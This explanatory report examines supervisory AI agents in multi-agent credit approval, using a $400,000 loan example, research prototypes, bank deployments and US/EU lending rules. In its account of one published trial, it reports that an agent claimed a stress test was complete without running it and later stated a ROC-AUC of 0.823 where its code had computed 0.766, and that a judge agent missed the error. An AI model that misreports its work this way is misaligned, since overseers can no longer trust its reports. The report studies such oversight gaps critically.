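# Supervisory agents in multi-agent credit approval: what they check and what they miss

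## What is a supervisory agent in credit approval?

A supervisory agent is an AI agent that reads the output of other AI agents and accepts it, returns it for correction, overrides it or passes the case to a person. In credit approval, the other agents each do one part of the assessment of a loan application. For example, one might rate the borrower's risk while another adds up what the lender already stands to lose.

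AI has entered lending gradually. According to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), software may score a company, rate its risk and enter its accounts into the bank's standard format before a banker contacts it. The article describes a hypothetical bank that buys a tool only to enter accounts. The tool then begins to draft parts of the credit memo, and eventually the bank's risk ratings change with its output, though nobody decided to make it part of the approval process. Researchers have gone further by arranging language-model agents in layers, to rate companies in *CreditXAI* (2025) and to assess credit in *MASCA* (2025).

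### The steps of a credit decision

A loan decision starts with documents. The FDIC's *Commercial and Industrial Lending*, a guide for bank examiners at the US deposit insurer, lists what a business loan presentation should analyse, including the purpose and terms of the loan, the source of repayment, the collateral, the owners and managers, the accounts and projections, and the means of any guarantor. The documents must be complete as well as accurate. For small loans under the US Small Business Administration's (SBA) 7(a) guarantee programme, a lender must review the firm's two most recent months of bank activity. The Coleman Report's *SBA Hot Topic Tuesday* says this is to verify that the file captures all of the firm's commercial debt.

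The lender uses the documents to estimate the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a stated period. The Basel Committee, which sets international rules for banks, uses a period of one year. A bank usually sorts borrowers into rating grades and calculates what share of each grade defaults in a year. A probability of 2% therefore describes the borrower's grade, in which about two of every hundred firms default in a year.

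Two more estimates turn that probability into money. Loss given default is the percentage of the exposure that the lender would not recover, after selling collateral and so on. Exposure at default is the amount outstanding when the borrower stops paying. The Basel Committee, in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), multiplies the three:

Expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

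For a $400,000 loan with a 2% probability of default and a 45% loss given default, the expected loss is 2% × 45% × $400,000 = $3,600. This is the average loss per loan if, out of a hundred such loans, the lender loses nothing on 98 and $180,000 on each of the other two. Lenders treat it as a cost of doing business and cover it through interest rates and provisions. The 45% is illustrative. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* sets 45% for senior unsecured claims on financial firms and 40% for those on other companies. At 40%, the expected loss would be $3,200.

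The lender also has to measure its total exposure to the borrower, which is slightly different from exposure at default. Exposure at default counts what the borrower has drawn plus what it will probably draw before it defaults. A lending limit guards against the worst case, so a cautious lender counts undrawn commitments in full and includes every connected company. The Basel Committee's *General credit risk management* (2026) asks banks to treat companies under common ownership or control, or with other strong links such as shared management or family ties, as a single borrower, and to set limits that include off-balance-sheet commitments. In the US, the federal rule on *Lending Limits* (1995), in the eCFR, counts a national bank's qualifying commitment to lend as credit already extended. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Combination rules* (2014) also attribute one borrower's loan to another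 person who benefits directly from the money or forms a "common enterprise" with the borrower.

The tests against policy come next. They include the exposure limit and, usually, a minimum debt-service coverage ratio, which is annual cash earnings divided by annual loan payments. At a ratio of 1.0 the firm earns just enough to pay its lenders, and a higher minimum leaves a margin for a bad year. The minimum varies with the loan. SBA (2026) rules require 1.10 on small 7(a) loans, while the Coleman Report gives 1.15 for business expansions and 1.25 for initial acquisitions. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the same SBA revision raised the minimum for most changes of ownership from 1.15 to 1.25. The formula also varies. The FDIC lists three debt-service coverage ratios that differ in what they count as earnings and payments, so two competent analysts can report different ratios for the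 same firm.

A policy test gives a yes or a no, whereas expected loss is an amount the lender can price. A loan with a small expected loss can still exceed a policy limit.

At approval, someone commits the lender's money, and the lender then records the reasons. The Basel Committee wants an audit trail that names the people or committees who provided input and those who made the decision. It also wants a credit file that holds the financial statements, analyses, rating documents and internal memoranda. When a US lender refuses credit, the law may require it to give the applicant specific reasons.

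### One prepares, another approves

Banks rarely let one person handle every step of a credit approval. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk* (2025) distinguishes the staff who bring in the business from those who analyse the credit and those who approve it. A unit independent of the one that originated the loan should set or confirm the borrower's rating. Depending on the size and nature of the credit, approval may require one authorised signature, two joint signatures or a committee decision. These arrangements are not new, and the 2025 text revises one the committee first published in 2000.

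Separating loan preparation from approval has two purposes. Staff whose pay depends on loan volume have a motive to judge borrowers favorably, and an approver without that motive can correct for it. An approver may also catch mistakes, but only by checking more than the preparer's conclusion. The Basel Committee criticizes a related failure in syndicated loans, where several banks share one large loan. Some participants rely too heavily on the lead bank's analysis, and the committee tells each to do its own.

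A supervisory agent copies this arrangement in software. Subordinate agents prepare the case, and the supervisor acts as the approver. Dividing the work this way does not by itself make the supervisor independent, since a lender can run all of its agents on the same language model and the same data.

### Agents, and how they pass work on

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a language model combined with software that lets it act: tools it can call, a memory, and a channel to other agents. Many agents run in a loop. To total a borrower's debts to the lender, for example, the model writes a query to the loan database, and the surrounding software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input.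 The model then writes another query or a final answer.

An agent differs from a fixed workflow, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps beforehand. It can adapt to an unusual file, but it is less predictable because a model generates its words partly at random and may give different answers to the same question.

Most designs relevant to lending have an orchestrator, the software or agent that decides which agent runs when and what it sees. Reid and colleagues describe a hub-and-spoke pattern in which the orchestrator breaks the job into parts, assigns each to a specialist and assembles the results. The specialists generally do not see the whole task. For example, the agent that totals exposure may never see which set of accounts the risk-rating agent used.

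Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, explain the mechanics using loan underwriting as a running example. Worker agents extract the applicant's data, compute preliminary scores and draft risk assessments. They reach databases and other tools through one standard interface, the Model Context Protocol, and exchange tasks and intermediate results through another, the Agent-to-Agent protocol. A shared store records each application's progress. Before a combined result enters the store, the software checks it against a schema, which specifies the form the data should take. These protocols govern a message's form and route, but the designer still has to choose its content. The exposure agent might send only a total, or it might also list every account behind it. A supervisor that receives only the total has much less to check.

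People sometimes question a number that looks odd. Reid and colleagues argue that language-model agents typically build on whatever another agent gives them. If that is right, a chain of agents lacks an informal safeguard that bank staff provide, so formal review has to catch more errors.

### Four jobs under one name

Writers on these systems use "supervisor" and "supervisory" for different jobs, so a lender buying a system with a supervisor needs to know which job the supervisor does.

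The orchestrator handles scheduling. Reid and colleagues use "supervising agent" for an agent that allocates tasks. Such an agent can move a loan file from one specialist to the next and on to a final memo without checking any of the file's numbers.

Monitoring means watching the system as a whole over time. Adimulam and colleagues place their "support agents" at a supervisory level. In underwriting, these agents track how long decisions take, whether a risk model has drifted and whether approval rates show odd patterns. Monitoring can reveal, for example, that approvals have doubled since March, but it is not meant to establish whether an individual loan was sound.

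Reviewing means checking whether the other agents' output on an individual file is right. Adimulam and colleagues assign this work to quality-assurance agents, which they class separately from supervisory agents. Quality-assurance agents verify the extracted customer data and compare it with compliance requirements. A reviewer can use fixed checks, such as a recalculation or a limit comparison, which run in ordinary code and give the same answer every time. It can also use model-based review, in which a language model assesses whether another agent's output is right.

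Approving a loan requires authority as well as judgement, so a reviewer may find nothing wrong with a file and still have no power to lend. The Basel Committee expects a bank to designate who holds that power and to make someone accountable for each decision. Legal 500 argues that AI can help to assemble the credit file but cannot supply what the file is meant to prove, "that someone who understood this borrower made this decision." How far a lender may hand approval to software depends on the rules that apply to that lender.

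A supervisory agent, in the strict sense, reviews other agents' work and, in some designs, also approves it. Software that only schedules or only monitors that work is not a supervisory agent, even if it is called one.

### The example: a $400,000 loan

A small firm asks a lender for $400,000. The firm belongs to a group of companies under common ownership. The lender's policy caps its exposure to the whole group at $1.5 million, counting undrawn credit lines in full, and requires a debt-service coverage ratio of at least 1.25. The group has already drawn $900,000, and one of the applicant's sister companies has an unused $300,000 credit line.

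Two subordinate agents work on the application and report to a supervisor. The risk checker rates the firm and computes its coverage ratio. The exposure estimator adds up what the lender has at stake. It also computes a coverage ratio to judge how much debt the firm can carry.

The exposure estimator misses the affiliate.

| | Exposure estimator's report | Correct under the policy |
|---|---|---|
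| Already drawn by the group | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| New loan | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Affiliate's undrawn line | missing | $300,000 |
| Total exposure | $1,300,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Against the $1.5 million limit | $200,000 below | $100,000 above |

Every entry in the report is correct, and so is the addition. The expected loss on the new loan is still $3,600, because it depends on the $400,000 and not on what a sister company might draw.

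The other fault is that the two agents use different earnings figures. The risk checker uses $260,000 from the firm's audited accounts, which an outside accountant has examined. The exposure estimator uses $310,000 from the management accounts, which the firm prepares for its own use and which are often more recent. Loan payments are $220,000 a year, so the risk checker calculates a ratio of 1.18, below the minimum of 1.25, while the exposure estimator calculates 1.41, above it. The firm needs earnings of $275,000 to meet the minimum, which is $15,000 more than the audited figure and $35,000 less than the management figure.

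Both agents divided correctly but used different evidence, and a policy that states only a minimum ratio doesn't specify which evidence counts. The SBA partly specifies this for acquisitions. The Coleman Report notes that lenders may not rely on projections of earnings after the purchase to meet the requirement. The choice of minimum also matters, since a ratio of 1.18 would satisfy the SBA's minimums of 1.10 for small loans and 1.15 for expansions.

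The loan passes both tests on the exposure estimator's figures, but fails both when the total includes the affiliate's credit line and the ratio uses the audited earnings. The supervisor now has the two agents' results, and it is unclear whether the supervisor, a fixed check or a person would catch the missing affiliate or the conflicting earnings.

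## How have supervised credit systems been built, and what did their tests show?

The top agent's job varies across multi-agent credit systems. It issues the final rating or decision in *CreditXAI* and *MASCA*, advises a person in a system from the US card issuer Discover Financial Services, and only directs requests in CredWise, an academic prototype. None of the four papers reports how often the top agent caught another agent's mistake.

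### Who is at the top, and what it sees

*CreditXAI* rates US companies on the AAA to C scale that credit rating agencies use. Its seven agents all run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model. A business agent and a governance agent read the text of the company's 10-K, the annual report that listed US companies file with the securities regulator. A financial agent compares the company's accounts with the median for its industry. A composite agent combines the business and financial scores. A chief analyst issues the final rating, and a report writer explains it. The seventh agent, the "system supervisory agent", monitors inputs, outputs and information flows through LangSmith, a tool that logs what agents do.

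The chief analyst is closer to a supervisor in the strict sense than the supervisory agent, which the paper describes in two sentences without mentioning any power to stop a rating or send it back. The chief analyst receives the other agents' scores, ratings and reasons, and weights each by how consistent and reliable it seems. It works from their conclusions and not from the filings, so it would struggle to notice that an analyst had misread a figure.

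*MASCA* classifies individual borrowers as good or bad credit risks. Three agents clean the application data, write a profile of the applicant and calculate ratios such as debt to income. A risk team then examines credit history, income and debts, while another agent looks for reasons to lend. An optimiser weighs the risks against the rewards, and a "decision orchestrator" approves or rejects the application using the output of every layer. According to the paper, later layers validate earlier ones, but it describes no procedure for recalculating a ratio or returning a file.

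The Discover agents work one step earlier, on the statistical models that lenders use. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes two teams of agents, called crews. The modelling crew prepares data, then chooses, trains and tests a model. The second crew does model risk management, the process by which a bank validates and monitors its models. It compares the documentation with a modelling guide, retrains the model from the recorded settings, examines which inputs matter most and tests the model on distorted data. Each crew has a judge, a manager agent that reviews the other agents' code, actions and results. The judge can run code itself, which gives it more ways to check work than the chief analyst in *CreditXAI* has. However, the judge only advises, and a human expert chooses which agent runs next and corrects it when it fails.

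*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) also leaves the decision to a person. A statistical model estimates the applicant's probability of default. Other components find relevant passages in the lending policy and query a loan database, and the software assembles everything for a human reviewer. The policy passages cannot change the probability, and the database component can read records but not alter them. The prototype's "supervisor" is only an orchestrator that passes each request to the right component.

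*Agentic AI for Autonomous, Explainable, and Real-Time Credit Risk Decision-Making* (Kubam, 2024) proposes an agent that decides alone. It approves applicants whose probability of default is below a threshold and rejects those above it. An application goes to review only if the probability exactly equals the threshold, which will almost never happen when the probability has several decimal places. The claimed accuracy of 94.2% deserves little weight, because the paper doesn't name the dataset and, although dated December 2024, discusses work from 2025.

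| System | Top agent | What it receives | What it may do | Test of its checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CreditXAI* | Chief analyst | Other agents' scores, ratings and reasons | Issue the final rating | None that isolates it |
| *CreditXAI* | Supervisory agent | Logged inputs, outputs and messages | Monitor | None |
| *MASCA* | Decision orchestrator | Outputs of all layers | Approve or reject | Runs with fewer layers, but no count of errors caught |
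| Okpala and colleagues | Judge in each crew | Code, actions and results | Advise a human expert | None |
| Tiwari | Router | The user's request | Choose a component | Routing only: 43 of 45 correct |

### When two agents disagree

The composite agent in *CreditXAI* settles disagreements with a formula. The business and financial agents each produce a risk score between 0 and 1, and the composite score is a weighted average:

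Composite score = w × business score + (1 − w) × financial score

If the two scores differ by more than a set threshold, the weight w rises. The paper gives neither the threshold nor the weights. Suppose the business score is 0.3, the financial score is 0.7 and w is ordinarily 0.5, which gives a composite of 0.50. If the gap raises w to 0.7, the composite falls to 0.42, closer to the business score.

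This choice is surprising because the business agent, on its own, gave the correct rating in 54.1% of cases, against 64.7% for the financial agent. The text of an annual report might still be the better guide when the scores diverge, since it may mention a lawsuit or a lost customer before the accounts show any damage. The paper does not compare its rule with equal weights, so there is no evidence either way.

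A weighted average makes more sense for two opinions about risk than for two calculations of the same quantity from different evidence. In the $400,000 example, the coverage ratio was 1.18 on audited earnings and 1.41 on management accounts. The average is about 1.30, which is above the minimum of 1.25. A supervisor that averaged the two ratios would approve the result without checking which earnings figure the policy accepts.

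*MASCA* offers a theory of how one layer should treat reports from another. It models credit assessment as a signalling game, in which one party knows something and the other sees only a signal of it. In the paper's example, 60% of applicants have stable employment and all of them show a steady income. The other 40% have unstable employment, but 30% of these manage to look steady too. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a steady-looking applicant is in fact unstable:

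(0.4 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 16.7%

The lender gains 4 units from approving a stable applicant and loses 2 from approving an unstable one. Approving everyone who looks steady therefore earns 0.833 × 4 − 0.167 × 2 = 3.0 units on average. The paper compares this with a payoff of 5 for rejecting and concludes that the lender should reject.

That comparison is wrong. The lender earns 5 only by rejecting an unstable applicant, and 16.7% of this group are unstable. The paper gives no payoff for rejecting a stable applicant. If that payoff is zero, rejecting everyone earns 0.83 units on average, and approval is much better. Rejection would be better only if more than about 86% of unstable applicants looked steady.

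The underlying idea is still useful to a supervisor. A report is worth trusting to the extent that a faulty file would have produced a different report. The exposure estimator's total would be the same $1.3 million whether it searched for affiliates and found no other debt or never searched. However, the paper does not show that its language models calculate any of these probabilities. Its evidence that the system can tell the two types of borrower apart is that the system approved 83% of good borrowers, but a system that approved everybody would approve 100% of them.

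### What the accuracy figures measure

The *CreditXAI* dataset holds 5,403 records, each covering one company in one year. The researchers set some aside as history for the agents to consult and tested the system on the rest. A rating counted as correct if it matched the one from a major rating agency.

| Source of the rating | Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Business agent | Report text | 0.541 |
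| Governance agent | Report text | 0.563 |
| Financial agent | Accounts | 0.647 |
| Best earlier model without agents | Text and accounts | 0.656 |
| Composite agent | Business and financial results | 0.713 |
| Chief analyst | All of the agents' results | 0.726 |

The chief analyst agreed with the rating agency in about 73% of cases, which is evidence that the system can imitate an agency. This agreement does not show whether the companies later defaulted, or whether a particular loan to one of them would have met the lender's policy.

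*MASCA* comes closer to a loan decision. Its main test used 200 cases from a German dataset that labels borrowers as good or bad risks. The best version combined two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and reached an accuracy of 60%. A single GPT-4o prompt with no agents scored 45.5%. The paper also reports the share of approved borrowers who were good risks, 65.48%, and the share of good risks whom the system approved, 83.33%. Together these figures imply the following results:

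| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good risks | 110 | 22 | 132 |
| Bad risks | 58 | 10 | 68 |

Approving all 200 applicants would have been right 66% of the time, more often than the best system. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a bad loan usually costs a lender more than a good loan earns. The more serious problem is that the best system's screening slightly raised the share of bad risks, from 34% of applicants to 34.5% of those it approved.

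On a second dataset of 2,690 loans, the multi-agent version was 66.67% accurate, compared with 61% for the better of two single models. The reported figures imply that about 81% of these borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would again have been more accurate. This time the screening did help, because good risks made up 87.9% of approved borrowers. That share was slightly higher for the single models, at 88.8% and 89.6%, but they rejected more good borrowers.

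The researchers also changed only the applicant's gender in 115 cases, and the decision changed in 14 of them. The decision orchestrator could not detect this because it received one version of each application at a time.

Tiwari evaluated the CredWise prototype on loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. Its statistical model is XGBoost, which adds together the results of many small decision trees. Tiwari trained it on loans issued between 2007 and 2016 and tested it on 56,311 loans issued in 2018. This is a fairer test than mixing the years, because lenders have to use past loans to predict how new ones will turn out. But the dataset leaves out loans that borrowers were still repaying, so the 2018 test covers only loans that had already ended.

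The model had a ROC-AUC of 0.7109, which means it would give a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who repaid about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged 5,749 of the 8,867 borrowers who defaulted, but also 16,342 who repaid, so roughly three in four of its warnings were false alarms.

Tiwari then calibrated the model, adjusting its probabilities so that, for example, about 20% of the borrowers given a 20% chance of default actually default. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Calibration cut it from 0.2157 to 0.1273, only slightly better than the 0.1327 from giving every borrower the average default rate of 15.75%. Most of the gain came from correcting probabilities that were far too high and would have inflated every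 estimate of expected loss.

The tests of the agents were far smaller. The router sent 43 of 45 requests to the right component and classified some database questions as risk questions. The best search method ranked the correct policy section first for 26 of 28 queries. Tiwari ran the complete workflow on one applicant and confirmed that the output contained all the required parts, but did not test whether reviewers made better decisions with the package than without it.

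### Supervision, or more data and computation?

Past ratings account for much of the accuracy in *CreditXAI*. The financial agent starts from the company's earlier rating and decides whether the new accounts justify a change. The business agent measures how closely the current report resembles those of earlier years and gives more weight to the ratings from similar years. When the researchers removed this history, the composite agent's accuracy fell from 0.713 to 0.315, less than half that of the best model without agents. The business agent's accuracy fell from 0.541 to 0.013.

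Agency ratings tend to change slowly, so a program that repeated last year's rating might also do well. The paper does not report that comparison or whether the earlier models had past ratings to work with. If they did not, the test partly measured the difference in information between the systems.

Combining different kinds of evidence also helped. The composite agent, which added the business score, beat the financial agent by 6.6 percentage points. A conventional neural network gained more, rising from 0.522 with accounts alone to 0.656 with accounts and report text. That network had no agents, so supervision cannot explain its improvement.

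The remaining 1.3-point difference between the composite agent and the chief analyst does not measure the effect of supervision, because the chief analyst also receives the governance agent's findings. A formula that added the governance score might have done as well. The paper also does not give the number of test cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

*MASCA* reports that accuracy rose as levels were added, from 46% with all of the agents on one level to 53.77% with two levels and 60% with the full hierarchy. The researchers attribute the gains to specialisation and error correction. But the full hierarchy reached 60% only when it mixed two language models. It scored 51% with GPT-4o alone and 53.5% with o3-mini alone, the latter about the same as the two-level version. The paper does not state which models the smaller versions used, so the last gain could come from the extra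 layer or from the mixture of models.

Each added layer also requires more calls to a language model, and a single agent might improve if it used the same amount of computation to re-read the file. With only 200 cases, chance alone can move a score of 60% by about seven points in either direction, roughly the gap between the two-level version and the full hierarchy. Isolating the supervisor's effect would require a test that holds the data, models and computation fixed and changes only whether the supervisor reviews the file.

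The agents in Tiwari's CredWise prototype cannot change the model's probability, so its ROC-AUC would be the same without them. In a separate experiment, adding the interest rate, monthly payment and loan grade raised the model's ROC-AUC from 0.6985 to 0.7198. The interest rate and grade largely reflect the lender's existing view of the borrower, much as past ratings do in *CreditXAI*.

### One review, step by step

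The logs published by Okpala and colleagues are the most detailed record of agents checking other agents' work. In one trial on a public dataset of 32,581 loans, the modelling crew built a model that predicted default with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for an automated model-building tool that used no agents.

The second crew's compliance agent first compared the modelling crew's documentation with the modelling guide and concluded that the modellers had followed the guide closely. An AI system had written the guide for the demonstration, so the check did not involve a real bank's standards.

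The replication agent ran next, but its code crashed. The human expert told it which software library to import, and on the second attempt it retrained the model and again got 93.4%. This showed that the recorded settings were enough to reproduce the result, but could not show that the data were right, since a model retrained on the same faulty data will reproduce the same faults.

Another agent was supposed to test the model on distorted data. It created the data and reported that the task was complete without running the model on them. The human expert noticed the missing output, read the code and told the agent what it had left out. On the next run, accuracy fell to 79.1% when the agent replaced numerical inputs with random values. A model that always predicted the more common outcome would have scored 78.2%. Some loss is inevitable when inputs become random, so the test shows how heavily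 the model relies on its numerical inputs. It is a weaker guide to how the model would perform in a recession, when incomes and interest rates change together.

The agent also misreported the result of this test. The code had calculated a ROC-AUC of 0.766 on the randomised data, but the agent's final answer gave 0.823. In the published extracts from its assessment, the judge praises the agents' proficiency and does not mention the discrepancy. The judge had a tool for running code and used a different language model (DeepSeek-R1) from the agent it was reviewing (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Ordinary code could have found the error by comparing the two numbers.

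The second crew may have missed a larger problem in another trial. On a public dataset of credit card applications, the agents' model scored about 99.9%, and so did two models built without agents. The most influential inputs included whether the applicant had a work phone and the size of the family. A reviewer should be suspicious of near-perfect prediction from such inputs. The answer may have leaked into the inputs, because the researchers counted each applicant's good and bad debts from the same column that defines default. Alternatively, almost every applicant may have belonged to one class. Okpala and colleagues instead took the model's stable performance on distorted data as a sign that it had captured the patterns well.

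These individual episodes cannot establish an error rate. Okpala and colleagues put the chance of an unexpected output at between 1% and 10% but describe no experiment behind that range. They checked the outputs themselves, and they did not plant errors for the judge to find or run the crews without a judge for comparison.

These experiments also all used older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their stronger successors would probably write better code and misreport fewer figures, but a stronger chief analyst still could not check a filing it never receives.

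### What banks have put into use

The clearest public example from a bank is a system that drafts credit memos. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, announced on 19 August 2026 that it had introduced credit-assessment agents for large and mid-sized corporate clients, according to The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit*. About 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers are to use them, after a pilot with 150 staff. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that the agents carry out more than 70 tasks and combine annual reports, industry research and internal records into the first draft of a memo. Bankers then do further research with the agents and add what they know about the client.

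DBS's *CEO Tan Shu Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank* explains that the memo is the request for approval of a loan amount, so the agents help prepare the case and approval is a separate step. But the relationship managers, who deal with the client, and the credit risk managers, who assess the risk, use the same agents. If the draft leaves out an affiliate's credit line, both may start with the same incomplete information.

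DBS estimates that credit memos and related work take up as much as 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it aims to cut this by at least 30%. For a manager who spends the full 40%, a 30% cut would free about 12% of working time. finews.asia gives no error rate for the drafts and mentions no supervisory agent. The saving will depend partly on how much of each draft the managers check, because tracing every figure to its source takes longer than editing the prose.

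Other banks appear to be more cautious with regulated decisions. The Business Times' *The rise of the ‘digital colleague’?* covers DBS and five other banks in Singapore, including OCBC, UOB and Citi, and names uses such as wealth advice, client onboarding and compliance. Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, told the newspaper that many banks were still running pilots in controlled settings. He expects it to be harder to use agents where their output affects a customer's risk rating.

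The Business Times also describes a design that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, unveiled in July 2026. Before an agent acts, software confirms that the agent is registered, looks up the controls that apply to the proposed action and determines how to handle it, then records the outcome. A lender could use this to stop an agent from approving a loan above its authority. The system would catch the missing affiliate only if someone had written a control that checks for missing affiliates.

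Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking banks' claims about AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition of an agentic bank and no agreed way to measure the return. A bank might use "agent" for anything from a drafting tool to software that can commit the bank's money. None of these accounts describes an agent that gives final approval to a loan, though a lender could have deployed one without announcing it.

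## What do lending rules require of such a system?

Lenders must comply with lending rules and answer for any breach, however many agents took part in a decision. A supervisory agent can help the lender comply, but it doesn't take over that responsibility. Only some of the rules are binding law, which regulators and courts can penalise a lender for breaching. Supervisory guidance describes what examiners look for or consider good practice, and an industry proposal matters only to a lender that adopts it. Several protections cover people but not companies, so they would not help the firm that wants to borrow $400,000.

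| Duty | Source of the duty | Force | Covers a loan to a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for a refusal | US Regulation B | Binding law | Yes, with lighter duties towards larger firms |
| Do not discriminate | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Binding law | Yes |
| Combine connected borrowers | US lending limits, EU large-exposure rules | Binding law | Yes |
| Control model risk | US guidance SR 26-2 | Supervisory guidance | Yes, but not generative or agentic AI |
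| Control AI agents | US examiner framework of November 2026 | Supervisory guidance | Yes |
| Let people oversee the AI | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Limit fully automated decisions | EU data protection law, Article 22 | Binding law | No |
| Check an agent's action before it happens | Singapore's SAFR white paper | Industry proposal | Yes, if the lender adopts it |

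### Giving reasons for a refusal

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 US law against discrimination in lending. A lender that refuses a consumer's completed application has 30 days to send an adverse action notice, which must either state the reasons or explain the applicant's right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones for the refusal. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help.

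Business borrowers have weaker rights to notice and reasons than consumers do. If a firm had revenue of $1 million or less in its last financial year, the lender has the same 30 days to notify it of a refusal, but may do so orally and may explain the right to reasons when the firm applies. A larger firm must be told the outcome within a reasonable time, and gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days.

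In the $400,000 example, the lender could give two specific reasons: its total exposure to the group would exceed its limit, and the firm's earnings do not cover its loan payments by a wide enough margin. A supervisor can use fixed checks to confirm that each reason on the notice matches a test the file failed, and that the notice goes out on time. The supervisor's job is harder if the agents below it blend their results. A lender that refused a loan because of a composite score like the one in *CreditXAI* would have to trace the score back to something like falling sales or heavy debt, because reporting only that the score was too high would not be enough. Even then, a plausible reason may not be the one that produced the result.

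The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on lenders' use of complex algorithms. In 2022 it rejected the excuse that a model is too opaque for the lender to give specific reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a sample form when it is not the real one. Circulars are guidance, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm that these two still stand before relying on them. The duty to give specific reasons is in Regulation B itself. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three changes the Bureau made to the regulation in 2026, none of which concerns the notices that give these reasons.

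### Discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant worse because of race, sex, religion, age or certain other characteristics. Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact as well, calling it the "effects test". Under this test, a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet as well by less harmful means. For example, a minimum income might exclude more women than men.

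The Bureau removed the effects test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. It adopted its November 2025 proposal unchanged after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). As amended, Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact. It is for the courts to decide whether the Act still does, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether they will agree with the Bureau.

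Two fair-lending nonprofits and two consultancies sued the Bureau on 27 May, and their lawsuit may settle the point. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports their claim that the Bureau acted contrary to law and exceeded its authority. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

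The change does not excuse a system like *MASCA*, whose decisions sometimes changed with the applicant's gender alone, because a decision that depends on gender is disparate treatment. A lender can withhold the gender field from every agent, or have ordinary code run each test application twice, changing only that field, and report any difference to the supervisor. Disparate impact shows up only in approval rates across many applicants, so a supervisor that reviews one file at a time will miss it. Lenders still have reasons to measure it. For example, in 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers home loans.

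### Connected borrowers

US law generally limits a national bank's loans to one borrower to 15% of the bank's capital and surplus, plus another 10% if readily marketable collateral fully secures the excess. A bank may have to combine two borrowers' loans if the borrowers form a common enterprise. They do, for instance, if both expect to repay from the same source and neither has other income that could fully repay its debts. Two companies also form a common enterprise if they are under common control and depend heavily on each other financially. The rule treats a company as dependent enough if at least half of its annual receipts or spending comes from transactions with the other.

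The EU limits a bank's exposure to a single borrower or group of connected borrowers to 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, its main buffer against losses. Its rules treat companies under common control as a single risk unless the bank can show otherwise. They also group companies with no common owner if financial trouble at one would probably make it hard for the other to repay.

The same group could count as one borrower under one of these definitions and as several under another. Suppose the lender in the example is a national bank with $10 million of capital and surplus. Its legal limit is $1.5 million, the same as its policy limit. The correct total of $1.6 million breaches the policy, which combines all companies under common ownership. It breaches US law only if the companies meet one of the tests for combination. If each company sells mainly to outside customers, buys mainly from outside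 suppliers and repays from its own income, they may count as separate borrowers. A European bank would have to combine them unless it could rebut the presumption.

A supervisor can help by asking for the facts that each definition requires. Ownership records may be enough for the policy, but the US test also requires figures for trade between the companies. Some facts emerge only after approval. If the applicant passes the $400,000 to a sister company without a genuine arm's-length transaction, US law attributes the loan to the sister as well, so an exposure total that was correct at approval could be wrong a month later.

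### Model risk

Until 2026, the main US guidance on model risk management was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition covers a statistical model of the probability of default. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind them, and therefore most fixed checks. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

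The guidance therefore covers the statistical model in a credit system but not the language-model supervisor that reviews its output. Under the same footnote, a bank still has to control the supervisor, but it decides what controls are needed through its general risk management. SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies can still act against a bank whose poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

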